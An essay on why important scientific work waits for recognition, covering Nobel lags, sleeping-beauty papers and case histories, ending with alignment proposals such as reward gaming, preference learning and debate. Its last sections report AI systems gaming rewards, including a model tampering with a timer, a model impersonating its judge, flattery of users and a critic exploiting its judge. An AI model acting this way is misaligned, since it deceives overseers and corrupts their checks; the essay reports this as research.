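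Turning the idea into a working telescope took decades. In 1973 physicists proposed DUMAND, a detector deep in the Pacific near Hawaii, but the project ended in 1995 and other teams carried on elsewhere. A 1988 paper by Halzen and John Learned had sketched a detector in Antarctic ice. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026), other researchers soon backed the idea and were testing sensors in ice within a few years. The resulting detector, AMANDA, filled 0.015 cubic kilometres. *Neutrino Astronomy at High Energies* (2026) credits AMANDA and an even smaller detector in Lake Baikal with the first proof that the method worked. AMANDA's successor, IceCube, fills a cubic kilometre and was completed in 2011.

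Even then, the search could have failed. *History of high-energy neutrino astronomy* (2019) explains that nobody could reliably predict how many high-energy neutrinos would arrive, so physicists wanted the largest detector they could build. IceCube was already running when Spiering (2012) wrote in *Towards High-Energy Neutrino Astronomy* that it might find none and leave the discovery to a later generation of telescopes. IceCube's team announced the discovery in 2013.

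Of the 38 years between Halzen's sketch and the prize, building the instrument and collecting the data took 25, and the committee's decision took 13. Counting from Markov's proposal adds another 28 years. The committee may have wanted to see what followed from the discovery. In those 13 years, IceCube (2026) reported evidence of neutrinos from two galaxies and, in 2023, from the Milky Way. But the Nobel archives stay closed for fifty years, so nobody outside the committee can say why it waited.

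Halzen's colleagues joined soon after 1988, without waiting the 13 years or the 25, because of an argument and some early tests. The collaboration now has about 450 scientists. Small detectors could test whether the ice was clear enough and whether the sensors worked, so the project's supporters had some evidence long before the discovery, but they had no evidence on whether there would be enough neutrinos to find.

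### Why the lag has grown

Becattini and colleagues think the most likely reason for the growing lag is that great discoveries have become rarer, so committees have to look further into the past for worthy winners. They accept that longer lives, longer training and the growing number of scientists must play some part, but argue that these changes should affect all fields about equally and so can't explain why the lag has grown faster in physics than in medicine.

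The argument is weak because it concerns only the difference between the fields. The rise that all three share could still come from the social changes that Becattini and colleagues set aside. The difference is also small, at 0.012 ± 0.002 a year against 0.008 ± 0.001. If those margins are standard errors, the difference is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

*Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (Gingras and Wallace, 2008) offers some independent support. Gingras and Wallace found that few contemporary physicists stand out in citations across all of physics, and took this as a sign that the field has seen few major changes of theory since the late 1960s. But they also note that physics grew and split into specialties over the same period. A physicist who transforms one specialty may rarely be cited in the others, so the same pattern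 could appear even if breakthroughs were as common as ever.

Yian Yin, who studies science computationally at Cornell University, has suggested to Nature that breakthroughs may instead be becoming more common. A prize can honour at most two discoveries a year, so if more than two deserve it, a queue builds up. Becattini and colleagues reply that some recent discoveries, such as graphene, won quickly. But a committee doesn't have to honour discoveries in the order they were made, so an outstanding one can win quickly despite the queue. Becattini and colleagues also argue that if breakthroughs were at least as frequent as before, there should be at least as many on the scale of relativity, and they don't see them. That may be right, but it is an impression they don't back with measurements. Either a shortage or a surplus of discoveries would lengthen the lag, so we can't tell from its growth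 which is happening.

The prize's rules could also lengthen the wait, because no more than three people can share one, which makes it awkward to honour work by large teams. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who has studied the distribution of the prizes, told Scientific American that the limit may even skew which discoveries get attention. IceCube's 450 scientists produced a single laureate. Large teams don't always wait long, however. The LIGO collaboration, with more than a thousand members, first detected gravitational waves in 2015, and three of its leaders won the physics prize in 2017.

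Committees also can't choose someone who has died, which gives them a reason to favour old work while its authors are alive. Henri Kagan, who shared the 2026 chemistry prize for work from 1986, was born in 1930. But the science prizes have gone to living people from the beginning, so the rule can't by itself explain why the lag has grown. Longer lives might, since they keep more scientists eligible for longer. The rule also hides the longest waits, because scientists who die before winning never enter the data. And it limits how long the lag can get. Becattini and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, the average age of new laureates would reach life expectancy by the end of the century. Santo Fortunato, one of the team, told Nature in 2023 that the growth "has to stop at some point".

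Some of the longest waits occurred because theories had to be confirmed first. Gingras and Wallace note that in almost every case experiments had rigorously confirmed a theory before its author won the physics prize. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) finds that the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 fit the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that discovering a new kind of thing takes both an observation of it and an at least partly correct idea of what it is. A theorist who is ahead of the experiments therefore has to wait for them, as Higgs did. But this does little to explain why the lag has grown. Gingras and Wallace found that most physics prizes since the 1980s have rewarded experimental results. If theories were the main cause of delay, the average wait should have become shorter.

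Some work goes unrewarded for decades because its importance isn't clear until other people have built on it. John Clarke, who shared the 2025 physics prize for experiments done forty years earlier, said that the team had "no way of understanding the importance" of the results, which depended on what other people would make of them. In the 1960s Syukuro Manabe, who shared the 2021 physics prize, modelled how gases move through a column of air. His model became a foundation for the computer models that scientists now use to predict the climate.

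### Recognition before the prize

Citation records show that many laureates were well known long before they won, so the lag does not simply measure how long colleagues take to notice good work. John Fenn won a share of the 2002 chemistry prize for a way of giving large biological molecules an electric charge so that chemists can analyse them. *How citation boosts promote scientific paradigm shifts and Nobel Prizes* (2011) found that citations to Fenn's landmark paper of 1989 rose sharply in its first years, more than a decade before the prize. All 124 laureates in the study, who won between 1990 and 2009, had at least one landmark paper with hundreds of citations over a decade. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the study identified landmark papers by their effect on citations, and they need not be the papers that won the prize.

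Forecasts made before the prize avoid that problem. Each year Clarivate, the company that runs the Web of Science, names scientists it considers likely winners, partly on the strength of their citations. Nobel laureates typically have at least one paper with 2,000 or more citations, which only about one in 8,000 papers published since 1970 has reached. By September 2021, 59 of the scientists Clarivate named had won, 37 of them within three years of being named, so at least these winners were prominent before a committee chose them.

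Gingras and Wallace tracked how highly each physics and chemistry laureate ranked by citations within their field in the years before and after the prize. Among those who won between 1901 and 1945, the average rank climbed steeply and peaked in the year of the award, although in physics the discovery was by then about twelve years old on average. The committees of that period were honouring scientists whom their colleagues already cited heavily.

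After 1970 the climb almost disappears, and most winners rank outside the top 500 in their field. Gingras and Wallace attribute this mainly to the growth and splitting of the fields, though it could also mean that committees now find people whom others have missed. The three winners of the 2001 physics prize ranked very low across physics as a whole, but the committee noticed them easily and gave them the prize only six years after they created a new state of matter, the Bose–Einstein condensate.

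Some prize-winning work did wait for attention. Physics Today traced the yearly citations of 176 prize-winning physics papers and found no typical pattern. Li and Shi (2016) searched 21,438 papers by laureates for ones whose citations kept growing exponentially over a long period, such as fifty years. They found 25, of which 10 met van Raan's criteria for a sleeping beauty. Most of the papers they searched hadn't won prizes, so these figures don't give the share of prize-winning work that colleagues overlooked, but they suggest that long neglect is rare even among the papers of very successful scientists. A researcher whose work has gone uncited for twenty years can't take much comfort from laureates who waited thirty years for the prize, because many of them were already famous in their fields while they waited.

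## Why does good work wait, and what ends the wait?

Most Nobel laureates had their colleagues' attention long before the prize. The few papers that went unnoticed waited for different reasons. Scientists may be unable to connect a result to anything they know, or they may reject it. The people who could use it may never see it, or it may need machines that nobody has.

A neglected paper saves later scientists time if they build on it. If they rediscover the result before finding the paper, its author gets some credit, but science would have gone much the same way without it.

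### Avery's DNA

In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported an experiment on the bacteria that cause pneumonia. These bacteria normally have a capsule that protects them from the body's defences, but one mutant strain lacks it and is fairly harmless. When the team added an extract of dead normal bacteria to the mutants, some of the mutants grew capsules and passed them on to their descendants. The team purified the active substance and found that it was DNA.

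In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent used this case to define a premature discovery as one whose implications nobody can connect to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. In 1944 most chemists thought that DNA consisted of the same four units repeating in a fixed order, and a molecule that repetitive can't carry hereditary information. Stent argued that geneticists knew about Avery's result but couldn't do much with it. He had joined a leading genetics group in 1948 and had missed the result's significance too.

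By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species, so DNA did not have to be monotonous. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of its DNA goes in and most of its protein stays outside. This convinced geneticists almost at once, although the experiment wasn't obviously cleaner than Avery's. The biologist H. V. Wyatt notes in *When does Information become Knowledge?* (1972) that about 20% of the virus's protein could not be removed from the infected bacteria, though less than 1% reached the next generation of viruses. Critics had complained for years that traces of protein might explain Avery's result, but nobody said the same of Hershey and Chase's. Geneticists were easier to persuade once chemists had given up the old picture of DNA.

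Whether Avery's work was ever neglected is disputed. Wyatt thought that geneticists had made little of it, partly because the title and summary contained no genetic terms and the paper came out in a medical journal. Lederberg (1972), in *Reply to H. V. Wyatt*, disagreed. At a 1946 meeting, other scientists had repeatedly asked him and Edward Tatum whether their own discovery, that bacteria can exchange genes, was just another case of what Avery had seen. In his first laboratory project, Lederberg had tried to repeat Avery's result in a mould.

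Glass, who had been at the same meeting, recalled in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity* (1974) that geneticists had suspended judgement until someone could rule out the protein. Over the next few years, researchers purified the DNA further, transferred other traits with it, including penicillin resistance, and got similar results in other bacteria. Glass concluded that there had been no unreasonable delay.

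Glass's account fits the record better than Stent's. Chargaff began studying DNA because of Avery's paper, so the work that removed the obstacle was a response to the discovery. Stent's definition may still be sound, but Avery's paper is a poor example of it, since eight years is not a long time to check a surprising claim.

### Mendel

Gregor Mendel crossed varieties of garden peas, counted how often each trait appeared in later generations and published the ratios in 1866. In the usual story, nobody noticed until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each found the same ratios. Stent argued that Mendel's work was premature because biologists in the 1860s couldn't connect separate units of heredity to anything they knew about anatomy and weren't used to statistics. By 1900 they had seen chromosomes divide and could match Mendel's units to something visible under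 a microscope.

But some botanists did notice Mendel's paper. Glass points out that the journal was quite widely distributed and that botanists cited Mendel in 1869 and 1881. Glass thinks these readers missed the point because they cared about crosses between species, and crosses between varieties of pea seemed to have little bearing on those. The historian Gliboff goes further, retelling the story on the assumption that the paper was not hard to find or understand, and that it was twentieth-century readers who misread it.

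Some historians argue that Mendel wanted to know whether hybrids could give rise to new species, an ordinary question for a plant breeder of the time, and wasn't looking for laws of heredity. In their view, geneticists read their own question into the paper after 1900. Correns also had a motive for drawing attention to Mendel, because de Vries had published before him and an earlier discoverer made de Vries's priority matter less. Mendel kept no diary, and historians still disagree about what he intended.

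Mendel's paper is the most famous case of delayed recognition, but it may not have saved anyone any work. All three rediscoverers said they had reached their results before reading it. If that is true, genetics would have begun in 1900 even without it.

### Resistance

In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that scholars had studied religious and ideological opposition to science but largely overlooked opposition from scientists. He attributed scientists' opposition to loyalty to existing theories, fixed ideas about method, rivalry between schools and deference to rank. In one of his examples, a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh reached the British Association without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then accepted it after learning who wrote it.

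Michael Polanyi had a much longer wait. Between 1914 and 1916 he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He assumed that the surface attracts each gas molecule whether or not other molecules are nearby. He had strong experimental evidence, but physicists had just discovered that electrical forces hold much of matter together, and electrical attraction would not behave this way. According to Stent, who draws on Polanyi's own account, leading scientists found the theory so ridiculous that Polanyi thought defending it further would end his career. He published on safer subjects instead.

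In the 1930s quantum mechanics provided a new account of the forces between molecules, which made Polanyi's assumption plausible. By Stent's definition, the theory was no longer premature. But chemists had dismissed it so thoroughly that they didn't rediscover it until the 1950s. The lack of a connection to accepted knowledge can explain the first fifteen or twenty years of the wait, and the theory's bad reputation probably explains much of the rest.

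Polanyi nevertheless defended the scientists who had rejected him. He argued that researchers need a shared view of how things work and have to presume that evidence against it is mistaken, even when they can't explain that evidence. Otherwise they would spend their time investigating anomalies, most of which turn out to be unimportant. He accepted that this policy would sometimes lead scientists to reject a correct theory.

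### The wrong readers

Sometimes the people who could use a paper work in another field. Ke and colleagues found that for about 80% of the top sleeping beauties, at least 75% of the citations came from other disciplines. These papers may have waited because they first reached the wrong readers, but in some cases the other field had no use for the result until decades later. The citation figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

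A paper's recognition can also depend on somebody remembering it. In 1986 the physicist Larry Romans worked out a new version of supergravity that contained an extra constant. Supergravity combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force-carrying particles. Physicists expected such theories to follow from string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, but nothing then known in string theory could produce the constant. Hardly anyone cited the paper for almost ten years.

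In 1995 Joseph Polchinski showed that D-branes, surfaces on which strings can end, are the sources of a family of fields. Physicists had been unable to identify these sources before. One kind of D-brane produces exactly the constant that Romans had needed. A colleague remembered Romans's old paper, and Polchinski cited it. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) counts that one citation in 1995 and eleven more in 1996. If the colleague had forgotten the paper, someone would probably have worked out the theory again, since it now had an obvious place in the subject.

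A single prince rarely wakes a sleeping beauty by itself. In most of van Raan's cases, several papers cited the sleeping beauty at about the same time, which suggests that a new interest was already spreading through the field. One paper from 1989, for example, received four citations in 2001 after twelve quiet years.

### Missing tools

*Knowledge and Prematurity* (Wyatt, 1975), a direct reply to Stent, argued that a discovery can also be premature because nobody has the technique to take it further. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin but could not purify it. Purification was hard, and few people thought the problem worth solving until another group of drugs, the sulphonamides, had made the idea of an antibiotic acceptable. The lack of a method and the lack of interest therefore reinforced each other.

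Van Raan's 2015 study gives some idea of how often new technology ends the wait. It covers 389 physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten. Van Raan describes why each of the ten most cited of those published between 1992 and 1994 became important. In six cases the reason was a new material or technology, such as graphene or the quantum computer. One of the six was a 1994 calculation of the shape silicon would take in sheets one atom thick. It was rarely cited for almost fifteen years, until shortly before researchers first saw structures of this kind in 2010. Ten papers are a small sample, and van Raan had not yet interviewed the scientists who drew attention to them.

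Van Raan also found that 53% of the 389 papers belonged to at least one applied field, such as applied physics or electrical engineering. In first results for chemistry, the share was about 70%, and every sleeping beauty in engineering counts as applied by definition. Van Raan concluded that about half of sleeping beauties could be "sleeping innovations", but doesn't report what share of ordinary physics papers would pass the same test. Applied physics makes up 13.7% of the sleeping beauties and 17.2% of all physics papers, while mathematical physics makes up 7.0% of the sleeping beauties and 1.3% of all physics papers. So many sleeping beauties are applied, but these figures give no reason to think that applied work is especially likely to be recognized late.

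Patents are a better sign that someone used a paper. *Sleeping beauties cited in patents* (van Raan, 2017) found that patents cite sleeping beauties significantly more often than normal papers. This may be partly because sleeping beauties end up with many citations of every kind, so equally successful papers would make a fairer comparison. In medicine, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) found that a rapidly growing share of sleeping beauties are cited in patents before they awaken, while most scientists are still ignoring them.

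Long-horizon safety research is most like the kind of work that people could state and partly analyse years before they had the machines to test it. Three cases from computing show how differently the wait can end.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that passes information through layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before. Training a network means finding good weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Researchers had already reinvented the method by then. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it for networks in 1974.

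In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. The network had about 10,000 adjustable weights, learned from about 7,300 images and took three days to train. It worked well, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. But on many other problems, rival methods did as well with less trouble, and by 2000 most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks.

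Neural networks came back after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered one in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its design was similar to that of LeCun's network and it also used backpropagation, but it was larger, with 60 million weights, and it learned from 1.2 million images. Its five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In 1989 there were no such cards and no collection of labelled photographs near that size.

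Better machines were only part of the explanation. The units in many early networks responded to their input along an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so over ten layers they can shrink the correction reaching the first layers by a factor of 4^10, or about a million, leaving those layers to learn almost nothing. The units in the 2012 network had a slope of 1 for any positive input, which largely avoids the problem. When Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network in 2022, it trained in about ninety seconds on a laptop. Adding later techniques, without any new data, cut its error rate by about 60%. In principle researchers could have found those techniques in 1989, but each attempt took three days, which limited how many they could make.

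Nobody had to rediscover the 1980s work, because Hinton, LeCun and a few others had kept at it while it was unpopular. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were Hinton's students. Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for network designs from the early 1980s other than the one that won in 2012. Hinton's prize-winning design had, however, helped revive interest in networks with many layers a few years before 2012. A funder in 1985 would have been right to back the whole field, because backing only the two designs that later earned the Nobel would have missed the one that worked best.

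### Gallager's codes

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that messages can travel over a noisy channel with almost no errors if the rate stays below a limit called the channel's capacity. The proof showed that suitable codes exist but didn't provide a practical one. Robert Gallager proposed a promising family of codes in a 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT and published the work in the next few years.

The sender adds extra bits to the message so that many small groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. The receiver can then use the other bits in a group to check a doubtful one. If each of the others has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that they point to the right value is

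[1 + Π(1 − 2p)] / 2

where Π means that one multiplies together the terms for all the other bits. In a group of three bits, with a 10% chance of error in each of the other two, this gives (1 + 0.8 × 0.8) / 2, or 82%.

Suppose the third bit arrived as a 1, also with a 10% chance of error, but two separate groups point to a 0. The odds in favour of a 1 start at 9 to 1. Each group multiplies them by 0.18 / 0.82, which brings them down to about 0.43 to 1, a probability of 30%. The bit is now probably a 0. The receiver does the same calculation for every bit, then repeats the whole process with the new probabilities until every group has an even number of 1s.

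Each bit belongs to only a few groups, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the message. It was still too much for the equipment of the 1960s. Gallager could simulate only short blocks, although the codes work best on long ones. Engineers chose codes that needed less computing, and for about thirty years few people were interested in Gallager's. Michael Tanner generalised them in 1981, but his paper also attracted little attention at first.

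In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which came closer to Shannon's limit than most experts had thought practical. Like Gallager's decoder, a turbo decoder improves its estimates by exchanging probabilities over many rounds, but the inventors had not taken the idea from him. The success of turbo codes led other researchers to look for similar codes. In the mid-1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes and used modern computers to show that, with long blocks, these codes performed almost as well as turbo codes.

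Gallager had been right about both the codes and how to decode them. Later researchers mainly changed how the bits were grouped. Gallager had put every bit in the same number of groups, but codes in which some bits belong to many more groups than others turned out to be much better. By 2001, simulations had come within 0.04 decibels of Shannon's limit. Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use codes of this family.

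The wait ended mostly through rediscovery, so Gallager's thesis helped later researchers less than its quality deserved. Researchers who found it in the 1990s did extend his method for calculating how much noise a code can withstand, but they found it only after others had shown by a different route that the approach worked.

### Quantum error correction

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Small disturbances easily spoil the combination, and in the mid-1990s some physicists thought this would make large quantum computers impossible. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping copies of it, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit directly destroys the combination.

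Peter Shor found a way round this in 1995. Shor's code spreads the state of one qubit over nine and measures only whether certain qubits agree. These measurements reveal where an error has occurred without revealing the stored state, so the computer can correct the error and leave the state intact. Over the next few years, several groups proved that if the error rate of the individual parts is below some threshold, adding more qubits can make errors in the stored state as rare as desired.

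For the surface code, which grew out of work by Alexei Kitaev in 1997, the relation is roughly

ε ∝ (p / p*)^((d + 1) / 2)

Here ε is the error rate of the protected qubit, p is the error rate of the physical parts and p* is the threshold. The distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored state without anyone detecting it. If p is half of p*, increasing d by 2 cuts ε in half. If p is above p*, a larger code increases ε.

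Experimenters demonstrated small codes from 1998 onwards, but they couldn't test this central prediction properly until their hardware was below the threshold. Google's researchers reached that point in 2024, twenty-nine years after Shor's paper, with a chip called Willow. As they raised the code's distance from 3 to 5 and then to 7, the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.1 each time, to 0.143% per round of correction. The largest code used 101 physical qubits.

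Physicists never neglected the theory during those years, and nobody had to reinvent it. In this respect, it resembles the Higgs boson more than Gallager's codes. Hardware teams used the error rate it gave them as a target.

Theorists also made the threshold easier to reach. Early estimates ranged from about one error in a million operations to one in ten thousand, far lower than the error rate of any hardware at the time. The surface code raised the threshold to nearly 1% and requires only neighbouring qubits to interact. The wait would have been much longer if theorists had stopped after proving that a threshold exists. They still have work to do, because the simple formula applies to independent errors, and Google's team also found rare bursts of errors that affect many qubits at once.

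### Ideas that waited and were wrong

Prematurity can explain why scientists ignore an idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea is right. Stent thought scientists could use the concept to judge current work, and gave two examples. One was the claim that an untrained animal could acquire a trained animal's memories through an injection of tissue extract. Stent called this theory premature "whether true or false", and added that the experiments were difficult to repeat. The other was extrasensory perception. Stent remembered a colleague arguing in 1948 that scientists had no right to ignore it merely because it conflicted with what they knew.

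Immanuel Velikovsky's supporters went further and claimed that later discoveries were proving him right. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Velikovsky argued that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, and that Venus passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC and caused the disasters in the Book of Exodus. Astronomers were furious, and some put so much pressure on the publisher that it gave up the book. Velikovsky had also predicted that Jupiter would give off radio signals and that Venus would be hot. Astronomers detected the signals in 1955, and by 1962 they had good evidence that Venus was very hot. That year a physicist and an astronomer, neither of whom accepted the theory, wrote to *Science* asking that Velikovsky be credited for the predictions.

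Velikovsky's theory was still wrong. Venus is hot because its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat, and its clouds are sulphuric acid, not the hydrocarbons he expected. Ice cores from Greenland contain no trace of a worldwide catastrophe at the time his theory requires. A supporter in 1955 could truthfully have said that scientists had resisted the book, that it was too far from accepted physics for them to judge it fairly, and that the decisive tests would have to wait for spacecraft, but none of this made the theory more likely to be right.

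## Which alignment ideas waited for stronger AI systems, and what became of them?

Most technical proposals that AI safety researchers discuss today are about ten years old or younger, and none has waited as long as Gallager's codes did. But AI systems have improved so much in that time that researchers have already tested several of them in ways that were impossible when they first appeared. Six have histories clear enough to date: warnings about reward gaming, learning from human preferences, debate, eliciting latent knowledge, heuristic arguments, and logical induction, a result in agent foundations.

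### Reward gaming (2016)

In reinforcement learning, an AI system trains to earn a high score, called a reward. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a system might find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. Programmers already knew of small cases, but they couldn't check whether systems able to do a programmer's job would behave this way, because none existed.

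Six months later, OpenAI gave a simple demonstration by training a system to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. In 2020 OpenAI researchers saw a similar effect in language models: when they trained a model too heavily to get high scores from an automatic judge of summaries, people liked its summaries less.

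By 2025 researchers could measure the problem in leading models. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of research-engineering tasks and found that it gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts (30%). On a larger set of software tasks the rate was below 1%, probably because the model couldn't see how METR would score them. In one case o3 had to make a program run faster and instead tampered with the timer. METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

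In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google language model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The 2016 warning correctly described the problem years before it affected commercial products, but nine years later there was still no reliable remedy.

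### Learning from human preferences (2017)

One way to avoid writing a bad reward is to let people supply it. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers, and the system then trained on its predictions. The reward model gives each clip a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

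P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two clips with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If clip A scores 2 points more than clip B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

The paper that proposed the method first tested it on a simulated robot, which learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Nobody could yet try it on a useful chatbot, because the language models of 2017 couldn't write coherently for long. OpenAI first applied it to language models in 2019. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, about five and a half years after the proposal. Resolution, an alignment non-profit that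 Geoffrey Irving and others founded in 2026, calls the method today's primary alignment technique.

### Did preference learning make AI safer?

Companies adopted the method because it made their products more useful. Its popularity therefore doesn't show whether it made AI safer, and researchers still disagree about that.

Defenders of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can point to measured improvements. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, models trained with RLHF made up information 21% of the time when they had to work from a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Christiano argued in 2023 that researchers had to get a simple method working before they could study the harder cases where people can't judge the answers. He thought RLHF had sped up AI development only slightly, since companies had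 other ways of making their models useful.

Critics reply that the method can teach a model merely to sound truthful (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). A sign of this came in 2017, when a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect on language models. People with a few minutes to check each answer accepted incorrect ones more often after the models had preference training, by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming. The models had become more convincing but no better at the tasks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the problem.

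Some critics also hold that preference learning did harm by making chatbots profitable, which drew money into building more powerful systems. One commenter on Christiano's 2026 essay *Returning to ARC* doubts that today's alignment techniques have done much at all, and thinks current models behave just as one would expect if developers had trained them only to be useful.

The two sides are partly making different comparisons. A chatbot with this training is probably safer to use than the same model without it, at least when users can recognise a bad answer. No experiment can show whether the world is safer than it would have been if useful chatbots had arrived a few years later. The two sides disagree less about more capable systems, because even people who value the method expect it to weaken when people can no longer judge the answers.

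### Debate (2018)

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In the paper's example, a judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument instead of comparing everything about the two places. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

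The idea has some mathematical support. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle a far larger class of problems this way than it is thought able to check directly.

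"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed having AI systems debate in ordinary language, but the dialogue systems of the time weren't good enough. The paper instead tested a toy version whose judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose which pixels to reveal.

The first tests of debate in ordinary language used people as debaters and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges a written argument for each of two answers, and the judges did no better than without them. The team found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that adding counter-arguments didn't help either.

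In 2023 Michael and colleagues recruited experienced student debaters and let the exchanges run longer. The debaters had read a story that the judges couldn't see, and could quote short passages from it. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. This was one of the first trials in which a language model did the arguing, five and a half years after the proposal.

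The result changed within months. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that AI debaters raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. But these debaters could quote from a text that the judge hadn't seen. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. Debate still beat the single adviser, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

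Some of the benefit of debate may come just from hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges got 65.7% of the hard questions right after a debate, 62.0% after hearing two opposed advisers who never responded to each other, and 56.7% after hearing one adviser. The exchange of arguments therefore accounts for less than half of the gain over a single adviser.

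Two experiments from 2026 come closer to the original proposal. Besides the model that learned to impersonate its judge, Kenton and colleagues trained a version with a critic that attacked each solution and earned reward when the judge rejected it. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy held up as training went on and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and in early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count. They think debate training will lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

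*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people with no expertise in the subject. About half of them started with a mistaken general belief about it. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The judges chose between two answers, and each experiment had only about a hundred judges, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. AI judges didn't improve comparably in most settings, and some became less accurate.

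Theorists could make progress without better models. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many parts that an honest opponent can't find the faulty one. Irving has said that later experiments were too small to detect this problem, so their results can't rule it out.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a bad one by picking a paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, however, a single bad one would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the paper's rules, Alice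 loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

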